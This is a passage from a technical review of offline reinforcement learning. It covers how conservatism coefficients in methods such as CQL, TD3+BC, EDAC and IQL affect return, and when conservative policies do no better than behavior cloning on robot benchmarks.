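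Data from an optimal policy have unlimited positive bias, since a learner can stay within them only by acting optimally. Trained with wrong rewards on expert data, all five algorithms reached expert level on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, although IQL and CQL did worse on Hopper. But if an expert occasionally takes very bad actions, those actions are in the data too, and a learner with wrong rewards may choose them. Behavior cloning can still work well in that case because it copies the bad actions only as rarely as the expert took them.

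The effect fails when the data offer many ways to survive. Every logged HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. Except on the expert data, policies trained on wrong rewards in most cases did no better than roughly matching the behavior policy or behavior cloning. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d come from many different policies. On these data, ATAC kept Hopper upright for more than 900 steps with every wrong reward, but policies trained on wrong rewards generally scored below those trained on the true one, because running fast takes more than staying upright.

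Li and colleagues also tested 15 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 10 logged runs from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat cloning, which often beat offline learning with the true reward. This result depends on how the data record success. They ended each run when the arm reached its goal and marked that state as final, so the learner treats it as a place where it can stay forever. In the original tasks, there is no such marker, every run lasts 500 steps, and the data generally have no positive bias.

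Other researchers have since found similar insensitivity to rewards. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) flipped a growing share of the reward labels in the data for PAINT, a method that learns from patients' preferences. Performance dropped significantly only when every label was wrong. The paper suggests that this may be due to pessimism, or to the fact that the policy that produced the data already aimed for good glucose control. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to exclude datasets on which the reward makes little difference. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL on zero rewards as a baseline for the same reason, and notes that offline learners largely ignore rewards when all the data come from experts.

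This insensitivity to rewards helps when the rewards are unreliable, but contributes to the loss of performance when they are accurate. Li and colleagues warn that a learner may reproduce social biases in its data even after someone relabels the rewards to correct those biases.

### Protection on average, not in every episode

The protection has limits even where the data are good. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CQL's policy has an expected return at most a margin ζ below the behavior policy's, and that ζ shrinks with more data per state. Because the guarantee covers average return, a policy can meet it and still do badly in some episodes. For example, a policy that scores 110 in nine episodes and 10 in the tenth has a mean of 100.

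Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for 10 episodes and compared the worst episode with the mean. TD3 trained online performed consistently across episodes, while CQL, TD3+BC and Fisher-BRC, another conservative method, varied far more. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy can't explain its variation. Fujimoto and Gu hypothesize that the offline policies generalize poorly to states missing from the data, since these policies never ran in the environment during training.

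Return also varied during training. Fujimoto and Gu tested each policy every 5,000 steps and compared the worst of the last 10 tests with the average. The offline methods again fluctuated much more than online TD3, so a policy's return can depend on when training stops. An offline learner can't go back to an earlier version that worked better, as an online learner can, because it has no test scores to choose by. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with random seeds. One PSPI setting averaged a score of 101.1 on the two tuning seeds and 58.8 on the ten new seeds used for the final result.

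Li and colleagues also tested safety directly on navigation tasks that have a separate cost for unsafe behavior. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The results were comparable to those of methods designed for safety, and costs were generally low. However, ATAC's cost was about four times that of the best specialized method on tasks that involve moving in a circle. Deleting unsafe transitions helps only if a safe policy can complete the task with the states that remain.

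### When the lower return is a fair price

On medium Hopper data, CQL scored 58.0, twice the 29.0 of behavior cloning, while unpenalized SAC failed almost completely at 0.8. TD3+BC later reached 99.5, so CQL gave up a lot of return. On narrow, imperfect data like these, losing tens of points can be worthwhile to avoid that kind of failure.

On expert Hopper data, CQL scored 109.9 and behavior cloning scored 109.0. Conservatism protects CQL from its critic's overestimates there, but cloning avoids them by having no critic. On random Hopper data, SAC did as well as CQL, so the penalty did not improve performance. Extra conservatism also did not help on the LOOP datasets where the best extra coefficient was zero, because the underlying algorithm had already limited the policy enough.

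A lower mean return is hard to justify as a way to avoid bad episodes without evidence that stricter conservatism prevents them. Fujimoto and Gu found high variation in methods that were already conservative, but did not test whether a stricter coefficient reduces it. Erring on the strict side is easiest to justify when the data are narrow and nobody can test the policy before using it, because too much conservatism usually leaves a policy about as good as the behavior in the data, while too little can leave one that barely works.

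## How sensitive is return to the strength of conservatism?

The best conservatism coefficient usually lies between the extremes. Researchers look for it with a *sweep*, training one method on one dataset at several coefficients and comparing the scores. In some sweeps the score barely changes, while in others it drops sharply. In one Hopper experiment, a fivefold increase in the coefficient lowered the score by 0.2 points on expert data and by 80 points on medium-replay data.

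### Which direction is stricter

Raising alpha makes CQL more conservative but TD3+BC less conservative, because alpha multiplies the penalty in CQL and the estimated value in TD3+BC. At zero, CQL has no penalty, and TD3+BC reduces to behavior cloning, which does not use the rewards.

Other methods get their conservatism from disagreement among critics. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon et al., 2021) introduced SAC-N, which trains N critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. Critics disagree most about actions outside the data, so this lowers the value of those actions most. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with 2 critics, 1.6 with 10 and 3 with 500. The paper's second method, EDAC, needs fewer critics because it adds a term, weighted by η, that pushes apart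 the critics' gradients with respect to the action, so their estimates diverge as soon as an action moves away from the logged ones.

| Method | Coefficient | Role | A larger value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | α | Multiplies the penalty on the critic's values | Stricter |
| TD3+BC | α | Multiplies the value term in the policy's objective | Looser |
| SAC-N | N | Number of critics | Stricter |
| EDAC | η | Weight on disagreement between critics | Stricter |
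| IQL | Expectile | Weight on the better logged actions in a state's value | Looser |
| IQL | Inverse temperature | Extra weight on those actions in the final cloning step | Looser |

### Sweeps of CQL

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, trained CQL at 12 values of α between 0 and 5, with two training runs for each value on the running robots. On Hopper and Walker2d, CQL's score was less sensitive to the coefficient than the score of their own method, MSG. On D4RL's medium and large mazes for the four-legged ant robot, CQL failed completely, and its published code did not reproduce the scores that Kumar and colleagues had reported. A tuning gap computed from CQL's sweep alone would be close to zero on these mazes, although MSG scored between 71 and 90 there, which shows that the data supported a much better policy.

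The effect of α is also hard to separate from other choices. An and colleagues tried α values of 5 and 10 with two policy learning rates, and kept 10 because it gave the best results on most datasets. On some datasets, such as HalfCheetah random, they could not reproduce the published score with a fixed α, so they switched to a version of CQL that adjusts α during training. Fujimoto and Gu also ran CQL with α at 10, but with a lower policy learning rate, a third as many training steps and an earlier release of D4RL. They got 27.1 on HalfCheetah medium-expert data, where An and colleagues got 95.0. On Hopper medium-replay data, the scores were 28.6 and 86.3. Because scores differ this much at the same default α, the results of a sweep apply only to the training setup used.

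An and colleagues also made CQL stricter by another route, adding critics and leaving the rest of the method alone.

| Critics in CQL | HalfCheetah medium | Hopper medium | Walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (standard) | 46.9 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 47.1 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 70.9 |
| 50 | 44.2 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| 100 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 71.3 |
| Behavior cloning | 43.2 | 54.1 | 70.9 |

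Increasing the number of critics from 2 to 5 made no real difference to CQL's return. With 100 critics, CQL scored about as well as behavior cloning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 10 points below it on Hopper. Return began to decline at 10 critics on Walker2d and at 50 on Hopper. Kim and Oh report that their successor to CQL is less sensitive to α.

### The Cube Double diagnostic

A natural way to choose the coefficient α without running the policy is to measure how close the policy stays to the data. Lin and colleagues tested whether this closeness correlates with success on Cube Double, a cube-handling task from the OGBench benchmark. They trained CQL for a million updates at several values of α and left the policy's objective unchanged, so α could affect the policy only through the critic.

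They measured closeness by comparing CQL's policy with a separate policy trained by behavior cloning. They took one state from the middle of each of 32 logged runs and sampled 1,000 actions from each policy in every state. They projected the actions onto a plane, drew a region that should contain about 95% of the cloned policy's actions, and counted how many of CQL's actions fell outside it.

The measured share of actions outside the data was lowest at α = 2, but the success rate peaked at α = 10. At still larger values, success fell and the policy came no closer to the data. Choosing α by closeness alone would therefore have given a lower success rate than was achievable. The measure is imperfect, because a flat projection can hide differences between actions, and an action that is unusual for the cloned policy may still occur in the data. Even so, the result suggests that closeness to the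 data is not a reliable substitute for return.

### Sweeps of TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu chose TD3+BC's α from 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, using one training run on the medium and expert Hopper data. They then used 2.5 on every dataset. When they varied α across all the running robots, 2 and 3 gave almost the same scores. Scores fell on some datasets at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the critic dominates.

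*SelfBC* covers a much wider range. It multiplies the cloning term by β and keeps α fixed, testing nine values of β from 1 down to 0.005 on 12 D4RL datasets. Only the ratio of the two terms affects which policy is best, so β = 0.1 is equivalent to α = 25 and β = 0.005 to α = 500. As β fell, the policy's average squared distance from the logged actions grew steadily, while the score at first improved and then declined.

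The constraint strength at which return collapses seems to depend on the data. One plot in *SelfBC* omits the loosest settings to keep the scale readable. On medium and medium-replay data it omits only β = 0.005, but on the expert and medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Hopper it omits every β of 0.05 or less. This suggests that policies trained on expert data drifted far from that data at a constraint about ten times stronger than on medium and medium-replay data. A looser constraint also offers little gain on expert data.

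TD3+BC's default coefficient of 2.5 worked less well after D4RL's maintainers revised the datasets. On medium Hopper data, one of the two datasets Fujimoto and Gu had tuned on, TD3+BC scored 99.5 in the original release and 59.3 in a later one. Other methods score above 100 on the later data, so worse data alone does not explain the drop. Part of it may come from a coefficient that no longer fits.

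### Methods with two coefficients

ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, has separate coefficients for the cloning term in the policy's objective and for a penalty in the critic. *SelfBC* reports an average score of 92.9 over 12 datasets for ReBRAC, against 82.7 for TD3+BC with its single α. The 10-point difference probably overstates the benefit of better coefficients, because ReBRAC also uses larger batches, deeper networks and normalization layers in the critic. The difference also varies widely by dataset. ReBRAC scored 43 points higher on Hopper medium, 37 higher on Hopper medium-replay and 17 higher on HalfCheetah medium, but 8 lower on Hopper expert and 5 lower on Walker2d medium-replay.

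IQL's settings affect different steps of the method. The expectile determines the value that IQL assigns to a state. In the two-action example, where 90% of the logged actions earn a reward of 1.0 and the rest earn 1.5, an expectile of 0.5 gives the average, 1.05. The value rises to 1.10 at 0.7, 1.25 at 0.9 and 1.46 at 0.99. A higher expectile passes more of a rare good action's value back to earlier states, but it also relies more on the highest estimates, which may be errors.

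The inverse temperature determines how strongly IQL's final cloning step favors actions of high estimated value. The step weights each logged action by the exponential of the inverse temperature times the action's advantage over the state's value. At an inverse temperature of 1, the policy in the example takes the better action 15% of the time and earns 1.08. At 3 it takes that action 33% of the time and earns 1.17, and at 10 it does so 94% of the time and earns 1.47. The expectile doesn't affect these figures, because in a one-step task it changes every action's weight by the same factor.

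Lin and colleagues suspect that IQL's expectile hurts performance in long tasks with rare rewards, because the value of a good continuation shrinks at each step as it is propagated back. Their results give this limited support. They had each critic choose among actions proposed by the same cloned policy. On a puzzle task, an IQL critic reached 84% success and an ordinary Q-learning critic reached 87%, a difference within the variation between runs. The IQL critic did better in four of the other five environments.

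MSG trains each critic on its own targets, then values an action at the critics' average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. It can also add a CQL-style penalty with weight α. These two kinds of pessimism add up, and Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend a smaller α when the multiple is larger. With 64 critics, their best α was 0.5 or 1 on the smallest ant maze, 0.5 on the medium ones, and 0 or 0.1 on the large ones. Across the medium and large mazes, using no penalty was better than using one that was too strong, except with a single critic, where the standard deviation is always zero.

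### Why the best setting moves between tasks

As the two-action example showed, the largest α that can be used without lowering CQL's return is proportional to the scale of the rewards. Ghasemipour and colleagues followed common practice on the ant mazes and replaced each reward r with 4(r − 0.5), which turns 0 and 1 into −2 and 2. This makes the gap between success and failure four times wider, so an α of 5 is about as strict as an α of 1.25 with the original rewards. TD3+BC avoids this dependence on reward scale by rescaling the values.

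The number of action dimensions also affects how conservative a given coefficient makes the algorithm. In EDAC, the critics' normalized slopes have a total variance of at most 1, spread over all the dimensions. With d dimensions, the direction in which the critics disagree least gets at most 1/d of that variance, so actions along it may escape the penalty. An and colleagues used an η between 0 and 5 for the running robots, but between 200 and 1,000 on seven of eight datasets for a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand's datasets are also much smaller, some with only 25 human demonstrations, so the number of dimensions may not explain the whole difference.

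The number of action dimensions also matters for CQL, because it estimates its soft maximum over all actions from a few samples. In the Cube Double experiment, each estimate used 10 random actions, 10 from the current policy and 10 from the policy at the next state. If the critic has a false peak that covers a quarter of the range in each dimension, at least one of the 10 random samples hits it about 15% of the time with 3 dimensions, but only about 0.2% of the time with 6. With 6 dimensions, the penalty therefore mostly misses the peak until the policy has moved toward it, so the same α gives weaker protection.

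Narrow data can make a penalty both more necessary and more harmful. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG may need its CQL-style penalty on narrow data, such as an expert's, because the critics are never trained on poor actions and have no basis for estimating their value. They also recommend a stronger penalty for Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can greatly reduce return. But a frequency-based penalty also lowers return more on narrow data when a better action is rare. This conflict hardly arises on expert data, where the common action is already good, and is strongest on data from a mediocre policy that occasionally did something better.

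The best weight on the cloning term can differ by orders of magnitude between types of task. Lin and colleagues list OGBench's recommended weights for two goal-reaching methods, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) and quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL). CRL's weight is 0.1 on the mazes and 3 on the robot-arm and puzzle tasks, while QRL's is 0.001 to 0.003 on the mazes and 0.3 on the others. On the same task, CRL's weight is 10 to 100 times QRL's, so a good value for one method is a poor guide to the other.

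### What a wrong setting costs

To measure the loss in normalized points from using one coefficient for a group of datasets, one can compare the best shared coefficient with the best coefficient for each dataset. An and colleagues report the scores needed for this comparison in their sweep of EDAC's η on Hopper, which used 50 critics and four training runs per setting.

| Hopper data | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 | Best |
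|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 25.3 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 | 102.2 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 | 110.3 |
| Medium-expert | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 | 110.7 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 | 101.0 |
| Full-replay | 105.6 | 104.9 | 105.4 | 104.0 | 106.3 | 106.3 |
| Average | 48.1 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 70.7 | 92.6 |

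The best single setting, η = 1, averages 89.3, and choosing the best η for each dataset gives 92.6. The 3.4-point difference comes almost entirely from the random data, where η = 1 scores 18.6 points below the best setting. On the other five datasets, it is within a point of the best. The true difference is probably a little smaller, because picking the highest of five noisy scores favors lucky runs. On the random data, the winning score varied by about 10 points between runs.

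A poorly chosen setting lowers return far more. The average is 41 points lower at η = 0 than at η = 1, and 19 points lower at η = 5. The loosest setting scores about 95 points below the best setting on medium data and about 108 below it on expert data. The strictest setting usually loses less, but on medium-replay data it loses 80 points and ends at 20.6, close to behavior cloning's 16.6.

For CQL with extra critics, sharing one setting across datasets loses little return if the setting is in the range that works. Using 5 critics on all three medium datasets scores within 0.1 points, on average, of using the best number for each, while using 100 scores about 10 points lower. These comparisons cover few datasets, and EDAC's cover only one robot. Sharing a setting across several robots would probably lower return more. For SAC-N, An and colleagues chose 10 critics for HalfCheetah, mostly 20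 for Walker2d and 200 to 500 for Hopper. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested a variant of MSG that, like SAC-N, trains every critic toward the lowest estimate. Going from 4 critics to 64 lowered its score significantly on 7 of the 12 datasets for the running robots.

For a new problem, Fujimoto and Gu suggest adjusting the coefficient to strengthen the cloning term if the critic's values diverge and to weaken it if the policy performs much like the one that produced the data. These sweeps measured performance by running every policy in simulation.

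## When does a conservative policy do no better than copying the data?

Some conservative methods scored about the same as behavior cloning at the strict end of the sweeps. Even when well tuned, a conservative method only matches cloning on some datasets, though it wins by a wide margin on others. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to determine which datasets favor conservative methods, first with theory and then with experiments on CQL.

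### Two bounds on the loss

The theory starts from how closely the data resemble those an optimal policy would produce. Let d\*(s, a) be the share of time, discounted like the rewards, that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. The *concentrability coefficient*, C\*, is the smallest number for which

d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C\*

holds for every pair. Data from the optimal policy give C\* = 1. If the optimal policy relies on a pair that appears in the data only a tenth as often, C\* is at least 10.

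The bounds apply to tasks in which no run returns more than 1, for example a robot that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. S is the number of states and N the number of logged transitions. H is the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the discounted return. Without constants and logarithms, the expected gap to the optimum is at most

- (C\* − 1) · H / 2 + S · H / N for behavior cloning
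- √(C\* · S · H / N) + C\* · S · H / N for conservative offline reinforcement learning

The cloning algorithm copies the logged action frequencies and acts at random in states missing from the data. Its first term is the behavior policy's shortfall, which more data cannot reduce. Its second term covers the missing states and shrinks with more data. The conservative algorithm estimates values from the data and subtracts a penalty that is smaller for state-action pairs that appear more often. Both of its terms shrink as N grows, for any C\*.

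For a task with 50 states, γ = 0.99 (so H = 100) and 100,000 transitions, S · H / N is 0.05.

| C\* | Bound for cloning | Bound for conservative RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 1.0045 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 2 | above 1, so uninformative | 0.42 |

The two bounds cross near C\* = 1.0045. A demonstrator who takes the wrong action on only 1% of steps is already past this point, with a C\* of about 1.01. Over 100 steps that demonstrator errs about once, and the bound has to cover tasks in which a single error ruins the run. The crossing point is roughly 1 + 2 · √(S / (H · N)), so it moves closer to 1 as the task gets longer or the dataset larger.

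These figures are upper bounds, so the conservative algorithm's actual loss at C\* = 1 may be far smaller than 0.27. Restoring the constants would also move the crossing point. The comparison is firmer when the data come from an optimal policy. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that no offline learner can then guarantee a gap smaller than about S · H / N, which cloning already achieves up to logarithmic factors. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, where every learner has to guess.

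Data are rarely exactly optimal, however. People make mistakes, and even a faultless expert's data can have a C\* above 1 if the robot later starts from different positions than it did in the demonstrations.

### Critical states

The bounds describe the worst case, and many tasks are easier. A state is *non-critical* if it offers a large set of actions that each lose at most ε / H compared with the best one, while the other actions lose noticeably more. With ε = 0.05 and H = 100, each good action loses at most 0.0005, so 100 of them in a row lose at most 0.05. All other states are *critical*, because only a few of their actions are near-optimal.

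A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways and can usually undo a clumsy movement, but the grasp itself is critical. A vehicle has many acceptable headings in a wide tunnel but only a few in a narrow doorway. Every state on a path along a cliff is critical.

Cloning copies the demonstrator's occasional bad actions in all of these states. A method that uses rewards can avoid those actions in non-critical states, where it only needs to find one of many good actions and the rewards make these easy to identify, but it has no such advantage in critical states. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that if every policy spends at most a fraction 1 / H of its time in critical states (one step in 100 in the example), a policy-constraint algorithm does at least as well as cloning, up to constants. The proof assumes that the data visit states as often as the optimal policy does. It also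 assumes that the data contain every action in every state a minimum number of times, which is seldom true of demonstrations.

They tested the idea on three 10-by-10 grids with a goal, walls and lava, where the agent slips in an unintended direction 10% of the time. One grid had a single critical gap in a wall, another had three such gaps, and the third was a cliff walk. Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy. When the same policy had started from different positions, so that C\* exceeded 1, a conservative method and a policy-constraint method both did much better than cloning.

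### CQL against cloning on expert data

The larger experiments used CQL with rewards only for success. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and "medium" is the maze's size. The table covers only expert data, which came from scripted controllers for the maze and the robot arm and from people for the simulated hand. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned offline |
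|---|---|---|---|
| Medium AntMaze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Medium AntMaze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Large AntMaze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Arm: open drawer, grasp object | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Arm: close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Arm: move obstacle, open drawer, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Hand: hammer a nail | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Hand: open a door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
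| Hand: twirl a pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on eight of the nine tasks. On the medium maze, its success rate was less than half of cloning's, although it had the same data plus the rewards. After tuning, it matched cloning on that maze (its 2.7-point lead is well within the variation between runs) and clearly outperformed it on the arm tasks. On the human data for the hand, the two remained close.

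Kumar, Hong and colleagues tuned CQL without running a policy in the environment, by watching how the critic's values changed during training. On the hand tasks the values kept falling, which they took as a sign of overfitting, so they added dropout to randomly switch off parts of the network. On AntMaze the values rose and then settled, which they read as underfitting, so they added a regularizer meant to let the network fit more. For both groups of tasks they also tried seven settings of α between 0.01 and 20 and picked the smallest that kept the critic's values from diverging. Because the tuning changed the critic's network as well as its penalty, the 35 points that CQL recovered on the medium maze do not measure over-conservatism alone. They do show that a shortfall against cloning can come from poor training when the data are good enough. The comparison favored cloning, because its scores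 come from the best checkpoint found by running the policies.

CQL's largest gains over cloning came when it was trained on worse data. For the arm tasks, the researchers replaced the expert's runs with an equal number from a noisy version of the same controller, which often failed. CQL trained on these runs reached 85.7% on the task with the obstacle, where cloning the expert reached 14.5%. On the other two arm tasks it reached 90.3% against 17.4%, and 92.4% against 33.2%. A critic can learn what goes wrong after a small error from failed attempts near the right path, but perfect runs contain no mistakes or recoveries for a clone to learn from. In theory, when the noisy data cover the optimal policy's path well enough, the conservative bound grows with the square root of the horizon, while the cloning bound grows linearly.

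Kumar, Hong and colleagues therefore suggest an easy way to get noisy data, by training a clone and saving its successes and failures during evaluation. The user then runs offline reinforcement learning on all the data. This does not always work. In a similar experiment by Choi and Xu, CQL made a robot policy worse on the two tasks where most attempts had failed.

### How to recognize a collapse into cloning

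On narrow data, with about one logged action per state, a conservative method has few alternatives to that action because the frequency-based penalty is steep for any other. If all the data come from successful runs, the critic also has little signal for ranking actions, because nearly every logged action led to the same reward. In-sample methods are limited in the same way. If IQL's inverse temperature is 3 and the advantages lie between −0.05 and 0.05, the weights on the logged actions lie between 0.86 and 1.16, and the final policy-extraction step is almost plain cloning.

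*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) trained single policies for 16 simulated walking robots and found that IQL and cloning performed about equally on expert data. For walking forward, cloning scored 63.31 and IQL 63.39. For walking backward, the scores were 67.17 and 67.10. With data from the whole course of the experts' training, IQL scored 5 to 9 points higher.

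A return equal to cloning's is the first sign that a policy has collapsed to cloning, but it isn't conclusive, because both methods may have reached the highest possible score or two different policies may happen to earn the same return. The second sign is a small distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones. What counts as small depends on the data, because even a perfect clone has a distance above zero when the logged actions vary. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) splits TD3+BC's cloning term into the squared distance to the average logged action and the variance of the logged actions, which the policy can't affect. If the logged actions in a state have a variance of 0.04 and the learned policy's mean squared distance from them is 0.041, the policy is only about 0.03 from the average action and is effectively a clone. If the variance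 were 0.001, the same 0.041 would mean the policy had moved far from the average action.

The measured distance from the data also depends on which policy one measures. Choi, Cho and Hong trained a chain of four policies, each anchored to the one before it. Only the first supplied actions for the critic's targets, and only the last ran in the environment. The first stayed closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC's policy did, while the last moved farther away. Closeness to the data in the critic's targets therefore doesn't prove that the final policy merely copies the data.

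When a policy's return and its distance from the data both match those of behavior cloning, the natural next test is to loosen the conservatism coefficient. If return rises, over-conservatism caused the collapse. If the policy moves away from the data and return falls, either the data offer little room for improvement or the critic cannot find it. Lin and colleagues' Cube Double diagnostic showed that distance alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

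### Filtered cloning and a single improvement step

Plain cloning is a weak baseline when the data are mixed. Two simple methods use the rewards but leave out most of the components of offline reinforcement learning, so comparing against them shows whether those components help.

*Filtered behavior cloning* ranks the logged runs by return and clones only the best ones. Filtering lowers C\* but also lowers N. In the example above, with C\* = 1.01, cloning everything has a bound of 0.55. If discarding half the data left only optimal runs, the bound would fall to 0.10, well below the conservative method's 0.28. If only a tenth of the data were optimal, the bound would be 0.5, only slightly below 0.55. Filtering works on whole runs, so it can't stitch the good half of one run to the good half of another, and a conservative method that fails to beat it has not done any useful stitching.

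*One-step policy improvement* uses a critic only to evaluate the behavior policy. The critic's target uses the next action recorded in the data, so training never requires a value estimate for an unfamiliar action. The method then improves the policy once against that critic, under a constraint. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared this with the usual procedure, which repeatedly re-evaluates and improves the policy. Both methods used the same constraint, and each was tested at six strengths of it.

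| Data | Cloning | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| Hopper medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

On medium Hopper data, the repeated version gained 4 points over cloning, while a single step gained 33. Comparing only the repeated version with cloning might therefore have suggested that the data had little more to offer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the repeated version needs a stronger constraint to stay stable, because each round of improvement exploits the critic's errors and the next round compounds them. Repetition did help on random data, which contains many different actions.

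One step of policy improvement can do worse than repeated improvement when a good outcome depends on several uncommon choices in a row. Suppose that in state A a policy can stop and earn 0.5, or continue to state B. In B, 90% of the logged actions earn 0 and 10% earn 1. Continuing is worth 0.1 under the behavior policy, so one step of improvement produces a policy that stops in A. A second step would evaluate this improved policy, which picks the better action in B. Continuing would then be worth 1, so the new policy would continue and earn 1 instead of 0.5.

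Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that the advantage of further improvement steps can grow with the horizon when the behavior policy rarely takes the good actions. They tested this on seven Atari games, with data that were half expert play and half early exploration. CQL beat one-step improvement on five of them, sometimes by a lot (157.5 against 29.8 on Asterix, 125.0 against 22.5 on Seaquest). The one-step method won on Pong and Q\*bert. It used the same temperature for all seven games, although the best temperature varied a great deal between games, so some of CQL's lead may come from that restriction.

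### Human demonstrations

Conservative methods most often fail to match cloning when the data are a few dozen or a few hundred demonstrations, nearly all successful, as is common in robot training. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark now known as Robomimic, in which people steer a robot arm remotely. Its Can task is to put a can in a bin, and its Square task is to fit a square nut onto a rod. BCQ, an early conservative method, chooses only among actions resembling the logged ones.

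| Data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, one skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, one skilled operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Can, paired successes and failures | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |
| Can, data from a learning program | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |

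The paired dataset contains one successful and one failed attempt from each starting position, so the rewards should help a lot, yet both conservative methods, BCQ and CQL, lost to cloning. BCQ beat cloning on the data from a learning program, but CQL failed there too, which suggests that something in its setup was wrong for these tasks, apart from any difficulty with human data. Checkpoint selection can't explain the result, since Mandlekar and colleagues reported each run's best success rate in the simulator.

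In their experiments, filtering the demonstrations helped plain cloning but hurt the version with memory. Training on only the two best operators' demonstrations, a third of the total, raised plain cloning's success rate on Square from 52.7% to 58.7%. The same filter lowered the success rate of the version with memory from 78.0% to 66.0%, because that version gained more from the extra demonstrations than it lost to their quality.

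Human data differ from program-generated data in ways that may matter here. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) describe human trajectories as narrow, varied in strategy and correlated over time, so that the next movement depends on earlier ones as well as on the current state. When they cloned scripted controllers with these properties, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, even with unlimited data, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once succeeded much more often. The experiment tested only cloning, but a standard critic also evaluates single actions in single states, so it may well have the same problem.

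Action chunking, in which a policy commits to a short sequence of actions, has made cloning a much stronger baseline. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), chunking raised plain cloning on Square with six operators from 43.4% to 75.2%. A reinforcement-learning method that beats a clone without chunking by 20 points may therefore have beaten only a weak baseline.

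*MAC-v2* (2026) compares methods that all work from camera images. The cloned policy and its strongest competitors output chunks, which are sequences of actions. QC and QC-IFQL sample several chunks from a cloned policy and run the one their critic scores highest. MAC-v2 does the same but trains its critic on long rollouts of a learned model. LOMPO and OfflineDV2 are older methods that penalize uncertainty in a learned model.

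| Task | Cloning | QC | QC-IFQL | MAC-v2 | LOMPO | OfflineDV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, six operators | 97 | 97 | 92 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Square, six operators | 68 | 55 | 55 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| LIBERO-10, ten longer tasks | 80 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

No method clearly beat cloning. MAC-v2 led by 4 points on Square, which is small compared with the 10 to 21 points by which scores varied between runs. The paper attributes the LIBERO-10 result to most demonstrations solving a task in the same way, so the candidates hardly differ and the critic's choice changes little. The two methods that penalize uncertainty did far worse than if they had collapsed into cloning, which would have given them scores near 80 on LIBERO-10.

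A test on a physical robot had a similar result. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) collected 50 successful demonstrations of fitting a peg into a board with a clearance of 1 to 2 millimeters. The clone succeeded in 70% of 20 trials. Cal-QL, the milder variant of CQL, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 10% when it always took its preferred action and in 20% when it sampled its actions. The sampling version also made jerky movements absent from the demonstrations, which caused four safety violations. Dodeja and colleagues conclude that so few demonstrations, all of them successful, are not enough to learn a good critic. However, the clone also had a larger vision network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, while the reinforcement-learning agents used a small one. Part of the difference may therefore not be due to conservatism.

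## How does the loss vary from random to expert data?

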